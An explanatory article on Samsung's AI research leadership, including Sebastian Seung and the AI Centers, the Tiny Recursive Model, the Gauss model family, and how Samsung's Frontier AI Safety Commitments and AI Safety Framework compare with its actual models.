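# Samsung's AI research leadership and its frontier safety commitments

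## Samsung Research, its AI Centers and Sebastian Seung

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean company that runs as two largely separate businesses. The Device eXperience (DX) Division makes phones, computers, televisions, refrigerators, air conditioners and equipment for mobile networks. The Device Solutions (DS) Division makes memory chips and processors and runs a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. According to Samsung's 2023 sustainability report, *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2023*, the two divisions operate independently. Each has its own chief technology officer.

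In 2022 the DX Division took in 182.5 trillion won, compared with the chip division's 98.5 trillion, but made about half as much profit. The profit gap has since grown much wider. In the third quarter of 2026, chips brought in 106.5 trillion of the company's 107.44 trillion won in operating profit, Nam reported in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* (2026).

Samsung Research belongs to the DX Division, the less profitable half of the company. Samsung set it up in November 2017 as a single research organisation for its consumer products, and Samsung Research later developed Gauss, the company's family of generative AI models. The Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT), which does longer-term research, is separate and has its own head. The two are easy to confuse, especially in Montreal, where each opened an AI lab. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that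 took in the SAIT lab, said the Samsung Research lab worked mainly on robotics and connected objects.

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. In May 2024 Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about severe risks from such models, so it matters who directs the research those promises would cover.

### Seven AI Centers in a year

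Samsung Research opened its first AI Center in Seoul in November 2017, the month it was founded, and a second in Silicon Valley in January 2018. In May 2018, Samsung (2018) announced three more, in Cambridge, Toronto and Moscow, and said it wanted about 1,000 advanced AI researchers worldwide by 2020. Samsung (2018) added a centre in New York in September. Montreal followed in October, and Samsung (2018) called it the seventh centre "to open this year", but it was the sixth, because the Seoul centre opened in 2017.

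| City | Opening | Announced research | Head at or soon after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | November 2017 | No speciality announced | Geunbae Lee |
| Silicon Valley (Mountain View) | January 2018 | No speciality announced | Larry Heck |
| Cambridge, UK | 22 May 2018 | Human behaviour, emotion recognition, communication with users | Andrew Blake |
| Toronto | 24 May 2018 | Language understanding and computer vision | Sven Dickinson |
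| Moscow | 29 May 2018 (planned date) | AI algorithms | No single director announced |
| New York | 7 September 2018 | Robotics | Daniel D. Lee |
| Montreal | October 2018 | Machine learning, robotics, language and vision | Gregory Dudek |

Samsung's first announcement named Larry Heck, a specialist in virtual assistants, as the leader of the Toronto centre. Two days later, Samsung's *Toronto Lab to Help Lead Global AI Research & Development* (2018) identified the head of the lab as Sven Dickinson, a computer vision professor on leave from the University of Toronto, and Heck as the leader of the North American centres as a group. For Moscow, Samsung said only that it planned to bring in professors such as Dmitry Vetrov of the Higher School of Economics and Victor Lempitsky of the Skolkovo Institute to lead the research.

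Most of these people came from universities. Dudek taught at McGill, and Daniel Lee held a chair at the University of Pennsylvania. Blake, the main exception, had run Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge. Samsung (2018) expected its own Cambridge lab to bring it closer to British academics, and planned to expand its research and development staff in the UK from 250 to 400.

Samsung intended the work for products such as voice assistants and household robots. Heck spoke of making all of Samsung's connected devices intelligent by 2020, and argued at the Montreal opening that the important thing would be how the devices used AI together. Samsung expected those devices to produce a vast amount of data about their owners' lives, which it could use to tailor services to each person. It set out five principles for this research, the last of which was that AI should be "always safe", meaning that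 it should protect users' safety and privacy. Nothing in the 2018 announcements concerns the kind of risk that the 2024 commitments address, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, which is unsurprising given the focus on consumer products.

It is harder to establish which of the seven centres still operate than to establish when each one opened. In June 2022 Samsung moved the Montreal centre to a site twice the size, added 15 research scientists and gave it new work on wireless networks (Samsung, 2022). Samsung still put the worldwide total at seven then. So did the journalist Kim in September 2023, in *Samsung urged to secure lead in AI revolution*, which mentioned Silicon Valley and New York by name. In September 2026 Samsung hired the Stanford AI scholar Juan Carlos Niebles to lead its North America AI Center (Shaik, *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development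 in North America*, 2026). Shaik took the hire as a shift in strategy towards physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The hire is good evidence that Samsung still does AI research in North America, but it doesn't show whether all four of the original laboratories there remain open. For Cambridge and Moscow, the latest evidence is the September 2023 total, which came without a full list of cities.

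### Sebastian Seung

H. Sebastian Seung, a Korean-American neuroscientist whose Korean name is Seung Hyun-jun, rose higher at Samsung Research than any other outside scientist. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Harvard, worked at Bell Laboratories and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He joined Princeton in 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *H. Sebastian Seung*.

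Seung's field is computational neuroscience, the study of the brain using mathematics and computer science. Within it he helped found connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons. Researchers start with a stack of electron microscope images of brain tissue. A person or a program then follows each neuron's thin branches from one image to the next and marks the synapses, where it meets other neurons. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome. A laboratory could not do all this tracing by hand, so Seung's group trained neural networks to do much of it and recruited the public to help. The group's online game, Eyewire, drew more than 300,000 players from 150 countries, according to the Simons Foundation's *Sebastian Seung, Ph.D*.

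*Sebastian Seung*, a profile by the Canadian research institute CIFAR, lists a 2014 *Nature* paper on how the retina's wiring helps it detect the direction of movement. Connectomics can answer this sort of question by working out what a circuit does from how its cells connect. Seung's 2012 book *Connectome* makes a much larger claim in its subtitle, "How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are".

Seung was later one of the scientists behind the first complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons and 55 million synapses. The work took more than a decade, according to a passage by the journalist Ashlee Vance that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, so it overlapped with his years at Samsung.

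Samsung (2018) announced on 4 June 2018 that Seung and Daniel Lee were joining Samsung Research. Like Seung, Lee had studied physics at Harvard and worked at Bell Laboratories. He had then turned to machine learning and robots. According to Inquirer Technology's *Samsung hires two AI experts to boost machine learning* (2018), both would play a central part in building up fundamental research. Lee was to run a laboratory in New York. Seung became an executive vice president and Chief Research Scientist, advising Samsung on AI research that might lead to new businesses, and remained a professor at Princeton.

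Lee Jae-yong, then vice chairman and now executive chairman of Samsung Electronics, also listened to Seung's advice and took personal charge of the company's AI plans. In November 2019 he and Seung met Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep learning researcher who founded Mila, to discuss Samsung's AI strategy, according to Kim's *Yesterday 'Field', Today 'Talent'... Lee Jae-yong Accelerates 'New Samsung'*. In May 2020 Lee told a press conference that Samsung had to recruit talented outsiders to survive. Seung's promotion the following month was the first appointment to follow from that speech.

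On 24 June 2020 Samsung made Sebastian Seung president and head of Samsung Research. Hyun-suk Kim had held the post in 2018 while also running the consumer electronics business. Seung became responsible for 15 research and development centres and the seven AI Centers, spread over 13 countries, according to *Samsung Electronics Appoints AI Expert Sebastian Seung as Head of 'Samsung Research'*.

Seung held the post for about two and a half years. In December 2022 Samsung gave it to Cheun Kyung-whoon, then president of its network business, and also made him chief technology officer of the DX Division. According to Moon in *New Samsung Strengthens Synergy of '6G·AI'... Leading Communications and Driving AI*, the change was a way to bring sixth-generation mobile networks and AI closer together. (Moon spells Cheun's name Jeon Gyeonghun.) Seung took charge of cooperation with universities and industry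 worldwide.

Samsung announced Gauss in November 2023, eleven months after Seung had handed over Samsung Research to Cheun. Their roles are easy to confuse because in September 2023 the press was calling Seung "president of Global Research and Development" at Samsung Research and Cheun president of Samsung Research. At an internal meeting that month, Cheun told staff that the company's own generative AI would help with coding, summarise documents, handle email and eventually go into Samsung's devices. Seung may well have contributed to the groundwork, since the researchers worked under him until the end of 2022, but Cheun was responsible for the launch.

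It is unclear when Seung left Samsung altogether, and no announcement of his departure has come to light. By December 2025 he had founded a start-up called Memazing. Vance's *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (2025) covers the start-up and introduces him as a Princeton professor. Princeton Engineering's *Sebastian Seung* still lists him as faculty.

Several other outside experts had left by then. The Korea Times (2025) reported in March 2025 on a series of departures, including that of Wei Gu-yeon, a Harvard professor who had joined in 2019 as Samsung's first "fellow", its highest research rank. Wei led a team at Samsung Research's AI Center that was designing processors based on neural networks, and left in early 2024. The heads of Samsung's Big Data Center and of its robotics work, who had also joined in 2019, stepped down to advisory roles in late 2024.

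Former employees, speaking anonymously, blamed rivalry between executives and a habit of judging everything by individual performance. An earlier report in *Nikkei Asia* had cited the one-year contracts of the most senior managers, which leave little time for work that is slow to produce results. This is plausible, and it would matter for any long-term research, including safety research, but the evidence is thin. The newspaper did not mention Seung, and it acknowledged that the executives had their own reasons. The total number of people leaving Samsung Electronics hardly changed, from 6,359 in 2023 to 6,459 in 2024.

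### What Seung has said about AI

Seung's fullest published statement from his Samsung years is a September 2023 post on Mosaic, the company's internal site for sharing knowledge. He compared generative AI to the arrival of the personal computer in the 1980s. He predicted that a "Personal AI Revolution" as significant as the internet or the mobile phone would let anyone use AI to get more done.

Seung then asked where Samsung would fit. He divided the new industry into large platform companies, which provide the generative models, and small companies, which build on those models through their programming interfaces and keep a human involved. Samsung, as a device maker, was neither, and he said it had to work out quickly how to "strategically dominate the device layer". If Samsung followed his advice, it would compete on what AI does in a phone or a refrigerator, and could leave the largest,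 most capable models to others.

Seung wrote in the same post of a moment when "significant opportunities and threats coexist". In context, the threats are to Samsung's market position.

Earlier, at the opening of the New York centre in 2018, he said that AI had made revolutionary progress "by finally embracing neural networks", which are loosely modelled on the brain. In April 2019 he went further, arguing that AI would have to incorporate the brain's structures to reach its best form. He was speaking at the launch of Samsung's plan to invest in processors, and added that Korea was weak in such chips but could catch up with another wise investment. So the remark was partly a case for investment. It also fits the rest of his work, including Memazing, which aims to build digital brains in software from maps of animal brains.

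Seung does not appear to have spoken publicly about severe AI risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI systems. He represented Samsung at big commercial events, including its press conference at the CES electronics show in January 2023, and his known statements from those years are about products, talent and strategy. The closest material is from after his time as head, in the notes to a podcast interview, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025). There the host suggests that the work of Seung's company, Memazing, could lead to AI that uses less energy and could help in aligning AI systems with humans. These brief remarks are the host's and don't establish Seung's own views on AI safety.

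### The heads of Samsung Research since Seung

In November 2025 Samsung (2025) named Janghyun Yoon to succeed Cheun as chief technology officer of the DX Division and head of Samsung Research. Yoon had been chief executive of Samsung Venture Investment, and before that he worked in the mobile business on software platforms, connected devices and Tizen, Samsung's own operating system. In the same announcement, Samsung named the Harvard scientist Hongkun Park head of SAIT and made TM Roh head of the DX Division and co-chief executive. Cheun and Yoon both came to Samsung Research from Samsung's businesses, Cheun from networks and Yoon from software and investment, while the head before them was a professor from outside the company.

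Yoon's post did not change in the next annual reshuffle. Samsung's official notice, *삼성전자 사장단 인사* (2026), lists the six changes among its most senior executives announced on 20 November 2026. Hwang Sang-joon took over the memory business, Jo Sang-yeon the System LSI business, which designs processors, and Choi Won-joon the mobile business. The two co-chief executives, Roh and Jun Young-hyun, gave up direct charge of mobile and memory to concentrate on their divisions. Samsung also gained a new chief technology officer, Lee Jong-myung, but Lee works in the chip division and has no part in running Samsung Research.

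Within days, Samsung also made changes lower down, promoting 61 executives and senior specialists in the DX Division on 24 November, as 박 reported in *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* (2026). The youngest was Lee Jae-hoon, a 38-year-old at Samsung Research who prepares training data for its AI models. Two developers of humanoid robots were also promoted. Samsung reportedly plans to show a humanoid at CES in January 2027. Roh still personally heads the robotics office.

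A reorganisation of the whole division took effect on 1 December. According to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익*, it aimed to deepen specialised expertise, find new sources of growth and speed up execution. Samsung Research replaced its laboratory system with groups, according to IT之家's *三星成立直属CTO的健康AI研究小组，推动可穿戴设备创新* (2026), which cites the Korean *Financial News*. A new Health AI Group, which will develop ways to interpret readings from watches and rings, reports directly to Yoon, the chief technology officer. Han Chang-woo runs a group for physical AI, and Lee Gyeong-hun, a vice president, runs the one for agentic AI, systems that break a user's goal into tasks and call on other software to carry them out.

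## SAIT, the Gauss models and how they compare with frontier AI

Company insiders have led Samsung Research since late 2022, but Samsung chose an academic to lead SAIT. In November 2025 it named Hongkun Park, a Harvard professor of chemistry and physics who works on nanoscience and quantum science. Neither field is AI, so his appointment is weak evidence of what Samsung wants from SAIT's AI research.

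SAIT's clearest academic tie is between its Montreal laboratory, SAIL, and Mila. As recently as October 2025, SAIL researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau thanked Mila in *Less is More* for computing resources, software and technical assistance.

Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, gave a keynote at Samsung's annual AI Forum in September 2025, almost six years after meeting Lee Jae-yong and Seung. According to Samsung (2025), he warned that people could misuse today's models and that the models could bypass human control. As a safeguard he proposed Scientist AI, a model that would give truthful answers grounded in verified facts instead of imitating or pleasing people. The keynote gave severe AI risk a prominent place at a Samsung event, but Bengio was a guest, and the technical sessions that day were about using AI to design and make chips.

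At the same forum, Samsung gave its AI Researcher of the Year award to Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, Rose Yu of the University of California San Diego and Lerrel Pinto of New York University. The DS Division hosted the forum that day. Samsung's account of the event does not mention SAIT, so it is unclear how much SAIT is involved in the forum or the award.

The chip business has also been hiring its own AI researchers. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 딥러닝·데이터 전문가 영입…반도체 AX 가속* that in August 2026 it recruited Bohyung Han, a deep learning and computer vision specialist at Seoul National University, as a fellow to lead the development of AI models for semiconductor research. These would be specialist models for engineers. Han Tae-rin, a former engineering manager at Meta, joined at about the same time to put the division's data into a form that AI systems can use directly. The division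 also buys models. A month later, Daws (2026) reported in *Samsung taps Mistral AI models for semiconductor manufacturing* that Samsung would run models from the French company Mistral on its own premises for chip engineering and manufacturing.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The paper in which Jolicoeur-Martineau thanked Mila introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a neural network with about 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Large language models have billions, but TRM beat several of them on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of visual puzzles.

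An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Every puzzle has a different rule. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format.

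A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a single wrong piece can ruin it. TRM instead produces a whole grid at once and then repeatedly revises it. It keeps track of three things: the question *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of working notes *z*, which are numbers with no direct meaning as a solution. One small network, *f*, updates both the notes and the answer:

1. Update the notes from the question, the current answer and the old notes: *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*). Do this six times.
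2. Update the answer from the notes and the old answer: *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*). Do this once.
3. Run that cycle three times. This makes one improvement step.
4. Start the next improvement step from the latest *y* and *z*, for up to 16 steps.

The network has two layers, but it runs 21 times in each improvement step, so the data pass through 42 layers per step and 672 over all 16 steps. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct solution after every step, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it starts from. To save memory, the program traces errors back through only the last of the three cycles in each step.

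TRM simplifies an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which used two networks and had 27 million parameters. HRM's designers justified it partly by analogy with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the analogy and tested which parts of the design mattered on very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM solved 87.4%. TRM's score fell to 79.5% when its network had four layers and correspondingly fewer repetitions, and to 71.9% when a single set of numbers had to hold both the answer and the notes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a small network used many times is less prone to memorising its few training examples, but offers no supporting theory.

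On ARC-AGI, the paper gives these scores for the public evaluation puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 in a purpose-built system | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

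So TRM was ahead of some leading language models of 2025 and well behind others. Training it for ARC-AGI took little computing power, about three days on four H100 processors. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on the benchmark, gave the paper their first prize of $50,000. Large models improved quickly. By the end of 2025, according to the organisers' report by Chollet and colleagues, a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $31 per puzzle.

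Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that repeated revision contributes surprisingly little to TRM's success on ARC-AGI-1. A publicly released version of TRM scored 38.25% after the first round of revision and 40.5% after the last. Voting made a bigger difference. The standard procedure makes 1,000 variants of each puzzle by recolouring, rotating or shifting the grids, then takes the most common answer. The model scored 40% with voting and 29.25% with a single attempt.

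TRM receives an identification code with each puzzle, which it uses to look up a set of numbers it learned for that puzzle in training. In their most striking result, Roye-Azar and colleagues left the grids unchanged but replaced the code with a blank or random one, and the score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the code works as a key that retrieves a small stored program for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to check. They also tested only one trained version. Repetition seems to matter more for Sudoku, where Jolicoeur-Martineau's score fell to 73.7% with fewer repetitions. Still, it's hard to see how the model could solve an unfamiliar ARC puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

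TRM's scores don't make it a general-purpose model, mainly because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for each kind of puzzle. The variant that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. A language model can switch between puzzles, emails and computer programs without retraining. TRM also gives one fixed answer to each question, which suits a Sudoku but not a request for a story or a plan, where many answers would do. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes this limit in the paper and suggests extending the method to generative tasks.

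Others have since taken up that suggestion, and several groups have raised the Sudoku score above 95%. In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the notes after all. They made some of the numbers change slowly, read the answer only from those, and beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. The scores they cite for TRM's other successors are also for puzzles. SAIT's lab produced an influential idea about small networks, but the research that followed is still far from a model that could help with the dangerous tasks covered by the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

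### Gauss, from 2023 to 2026

Samsung's general-purpose models, the Gauss family, followed a security scare. In May 2023 Samsung banned outside generative AI systems after employees reportedly entered sensitive data into ChatGPT, according to The Decoder, which said the ban had probably led to Gauss. Park, in *Samsung unveils generative AI model ‘Gauss’*, described a narrower ban, covering only ChatGPT in some of the company's business divisions. Employees who could not use ChatGPT needed a substitute, and they became the first users of Gauss. A year after Gauss arrived, unions were still calling on Samsung to lift its AI ban, according to HCAMag's *Samsung Gauss2*.

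Samsung announced Gauss on 8 November 2023 at its AI Forum in Seoul. Samsung (2023) described three models. Gauss Language wrote emails, summarised documents and translated. Gauss Code powered code.i, an assistant that helped Samsung's programmers write and explain code and generate tests for it. Gauss Image created and edited pictures and sharpened low-resolution ones. Samsung gave no model sizes or test scores.

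The Korea Times' *Galaxy phones to feature Samsung's own generative AI* said Gauss would arrive with the Galaxy S24 phones in the first half of 2024. Samsung would not confirm this to reporters, Park wrote, but it demonstrated Gauss running on devices, where it could summarise text and correct grammar without sending personal information elsewhere.

The second generation, Gauss2, followed in November 2024. It replaced the three separate models with one design that handled language, code and images and came in three sizes. Compact was for phones and other devices with limited computing power, and Balanced was for general use. Supreme, the most capable, added mixture of experts to Balanced, a technique that saves computation by running only the specialised parts of the model that suit the task. Depending on the size, Gauss2 supported 9 to 14 human languages.

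Samsung (2024) claimed that Balanced and Supreme matched or beat "leading open-source generative AI models" at coding and at answering in languages such as English and Korean, and ran 1.5 to 3 times faster. It did not name those models, publish the scores or give the number of parameters, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The claim is also modest because it leaves out the closed models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling at the time.

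The figures for internal use are more concrete. By then about 60% of the DX Division's software developers used code.i, and monthly use had quadrupled since its launch in December 2023. Office staff had a Gauss chatbot for documents and email, and call centres used Gauss to sort and summarise customers' calls. These figures also come from Samsung, but they are consistent with Gauss being mainly a workplace tool in its first year.

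Samsung has said much less about the later versions. In November 2025, *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025) relayed a Korean report that Samsung Research had used Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash to build a drag-and-drop tool for employees to assemble AI agents. The lab was also testing Sirius, an internal search service for finding technical knowledge or the right colleague to ask. Shaik dates the first two generations of Gauss a year too late, so the article is not a reliable guide to the models' history.

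The newest versions are known only from references in Samsung's software. In November 2026 the website SammyGuru found several unannounced models listed in apps for One UI 9.5, the upcoming version of Samsung's phone software. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) relays the names, including Gauss 3.8 3B, Gauss 4 E2B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several versions of GaussA 30B. Samsung has not explained the names, but if it follows the usual conventions, the first two models have roughly 3 billion and 2 billion parameters. GaussA 26B-A4B would have 26 billion and use 4 billion of them per request.

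One of the apps also checks whether a Gauss model file is present on the phone, which suggests that Samsung is testing Gauss 4 E2B there. The same software lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a settings screen that only Samsung's system apps can open. SammyGuru guesses that engineers use the screen to compare models, which seems right. If so, Samsung is still developing Gauss but has not committed to using only Gauss.

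### Whose models run Galaxy AI

Galaxy AI is Samsung's name for the AI features on its phones and tablets, which do not necessarily use Gauss. According to PhoneArena, Samsung has always promoted Galaxy AI as a joint effort with Google. Samsung describes its strategy as a mix of developing its own models and forming partnerships.

Some features run on the phone. Others, including the writing assistant, the note assistant and generative photo editing, send the user's data to Samsung's servers (Siddiqui, 2026, *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI*). Users can switch on a setting that keeps all processing on the device, but they then lose those features. A feature that runs on Samsung's servers may still use another company's model, because Samsung can run models there that other developers have released for download.

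Samsung may be preparing to do that. In the test version of One UI 9.5, Siddiqui found code for an unannounced system that would process requests on Samsung's servers without revealing who had sent them. The code refers to Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, both available for download. Siddiqui could not confirm that any Galaxy AI feature uses either model today, and unfinished code often changes before release.

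Google's part in Galaxy AI is therefore substantial, but its exact share is unknown because Samsung does not appear to have published a list of the features and the model behind each.

### Is Gauss a frontier model?

Gauss is usually compared with the leading models of late 2026 by training computation, independent test results and public experience with the models, but each of these allows only a limited comparison.

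Training computation is a rough guide to how ambitious a model is. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and by six. Samsung has published neither number for any version of Gauss. The closest figure it has published is "approximately 1 trillion data points", the total in a summary of its training data (Samsung, 2026). It does not define a data point, which could be a token, an image or a whole document. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the computation used to train Gauss or compare it with that of other models.

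To rank a model independently, testers need either a copy of it or a service through which to send it questions. Samsung has not released Gauss2 for download, according to the *Samsung Gauss2* entry in LLMReference, an online catalogue of language models. It also lists no public provider and no benchmark scores. The entry is thin, so scores may exist elsewhere, but Samsung's own announcement contained none either. Without results on the same tests, it is impossible to tell whether Gauss is behind the leading models, or by how much.

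The indirect evidence suggests that Samsung does not have a frontier model. When Samsung described Gauss2, it compared the model with open-source ones. Its 2026 data summary lists translation, image editing and summarising text as the uses of its generative AI, all on the device. If the names in the One UI code mean what they seem to, the newest Gauss models have between 2 billion and 30 billion parameters, sizes that suit phones and modest servers. Samsung's chip engineers are also getting models from Mistral. A company with its own frontier model would have less reason to do that, although it might still want a second supplier.

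All this makes it unlikely that Samsung has built a frontier model, though it could have a larger one in-house that isn't publicly known. Whether the promises it made in Seoul apply to a company below the frontier depends on their wording.

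## What Samsung promised at the AI summits and what it has published

Samsung's promises in Seoul grew out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met there to discuss the risks of frontier AI.

The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Samsung Electronics. A post-summit report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2023) also names the company as a participant. Its representative was probably Cheun Kyung-whoon, then head of Samsung Research. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* (2023) reported that the British government had invited him, based on a Facebook post by another invitee, Ha Jung-woo of the Korean internet company Naver. The article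 was published before the summit, so it doesn't show whether Cheun attended in person.

The summit's best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI and the need for countries to work together on them. Only governments signed it, as the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows. Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page last updated in June 2026, says the declaration "commits participants" to further discussion and research, which could give the impression that Samsung signed it too.

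Just before the Bletchley summit, seven developers published their AI safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Samsung was not among them. Summit participants urged all frontier developers to do the same, and six months later in Seoul, companies promised in writing to do so by a set deadline.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Samsung was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the others as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Zhipu.ai from China; G42 and the Technology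 Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Naver from South Korea. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The British announcement includes supportive statements from 13 of the 16 companies, but none from Samsung. Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's executive chairman, addressed the summit by video that day. He said "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). He also talked about Samsung's low-power chips and its support for engineers and young people, as Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* reported. Neither newspaper quoted him on severe risks or on what Samsung would do about them.

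The Commitments consist of eight numbered promises, grouped under three outcomes. This is a condensed version of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents:

| Outcome | Promise | What each company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training |
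| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out promises I to IV |
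| Companies are accountable | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep promises I to V |
| Companies are suitably open with outsiders | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out promises I to VI, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models, its safety framework and whether it follows that framework |

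Most of this depends on the thresholds. Suppose a company decided that a model would pose an intolerable risk once it could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company would have to set out that threshold, explain how it chose it, and test how close each new model came. If a model reached it, the company could add safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or guarding its weights (the trained numbers someone would need to run a copy). It would then estimate the remaining risk and could go ahead only if that was below the threshold. If no safeguard was enough, it would have to abandon the model.

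Each company chooses its own thresholds. It can define them by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of the risk or by where people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed one. It should also take advice from trusted outsiders, including, where appropriate, its home government (South Korea's, in Samsung's case).

Alongside the eight promises, the companies affirmed a list of current good practices. They would red-team their frontier models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to look for severe and novel threats. They would also protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal employees, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

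The Commitments set no penalty for breaking them. A company may also change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. In the British announcement, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks but said regulation would have to accompany it.

The companies did set a deadline for one promise. They agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, due in France in early 2025, to show how they had met the Commitments.

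The Commitments are less clear about what a company without a frontier model should do. Wherever the text mentions a model, it means a frontier model, one at least as capable as the most advanced of its time. On a strict reading, a company that has none has nothing to assess and no thresholds to set. But the text requires all the named organisations to publish a framework and does not exempt those below the frontier. The British government also announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks". Samsung does not appear to have said, when it signed, which of its models it thought the Commitments covered.

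### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The next day, 22 May, Samsung joined a second, much broader set of promises called the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Fourteen companies announced it at the Global AI Forum, a side event of the summit. Eight of them had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six were Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom. Cisco joined in August, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which has the full text.

 

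The pledge has three parts. Under the first, on responsible development, companies should have internal policies to find and evaluate risks, feed test results back into a model's development, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They should also consider the results of outside tests, such as those by a government's AI safety institute, "where appropriate". In the second, on innovation, they promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, work with small firms and start-ups, and train people. In the third, they promise to spread the benefits of AI, including to developing countries and socially vulnerable groups.

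The Korea Times overstated one of the commitments when it reported that the companies had agreed to identify AI-generated content with watermarks. The pledge commits them only to "work towards the development of methodologies" for doing so.

The two Seoul documents overlap on risk management, and the companies behind the pledge promised to develop AI in line with the Commitments. But the pledge contains no thresholds, no commitment to hold back a dangerous model, and no deadline for publishing anything.

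On its June 2026 page, Samsung writes that it joined the pledge in Seoul, took part in the Paris summit in February 2025 and "fulfilled its commitments" under the pledge, including by announcing its AI Safety Framework. The framework may also count towards the pledge, which calls for risk management policies, but the deadline for publishing one came from the Commitments. Samsung's page does not mention the Commitments or say whether the company considers them fulfilled.

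### The AI Safety Framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is an undated five-page document about on-device AI in consumer electronics. Samsung says safety matters there for protecting users' privacy, making AI systems reliable and reducing the risk from malicious attacks. It is unclear whether the framework also covers the Galaxy AI features that run on Samsung's servers, because the stated scope is on-device AI but Samsung also writes that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment.

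The first of the framework's two main processes, data and model governance, begins before training. Staff plan what data they need and assess its quality and risks, monitor how they acquire it, verify and record it, and then register it. They track each registered dataset with a data card, a standard summary of its contents. Models get similar cards, along with a safety checklist and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability.

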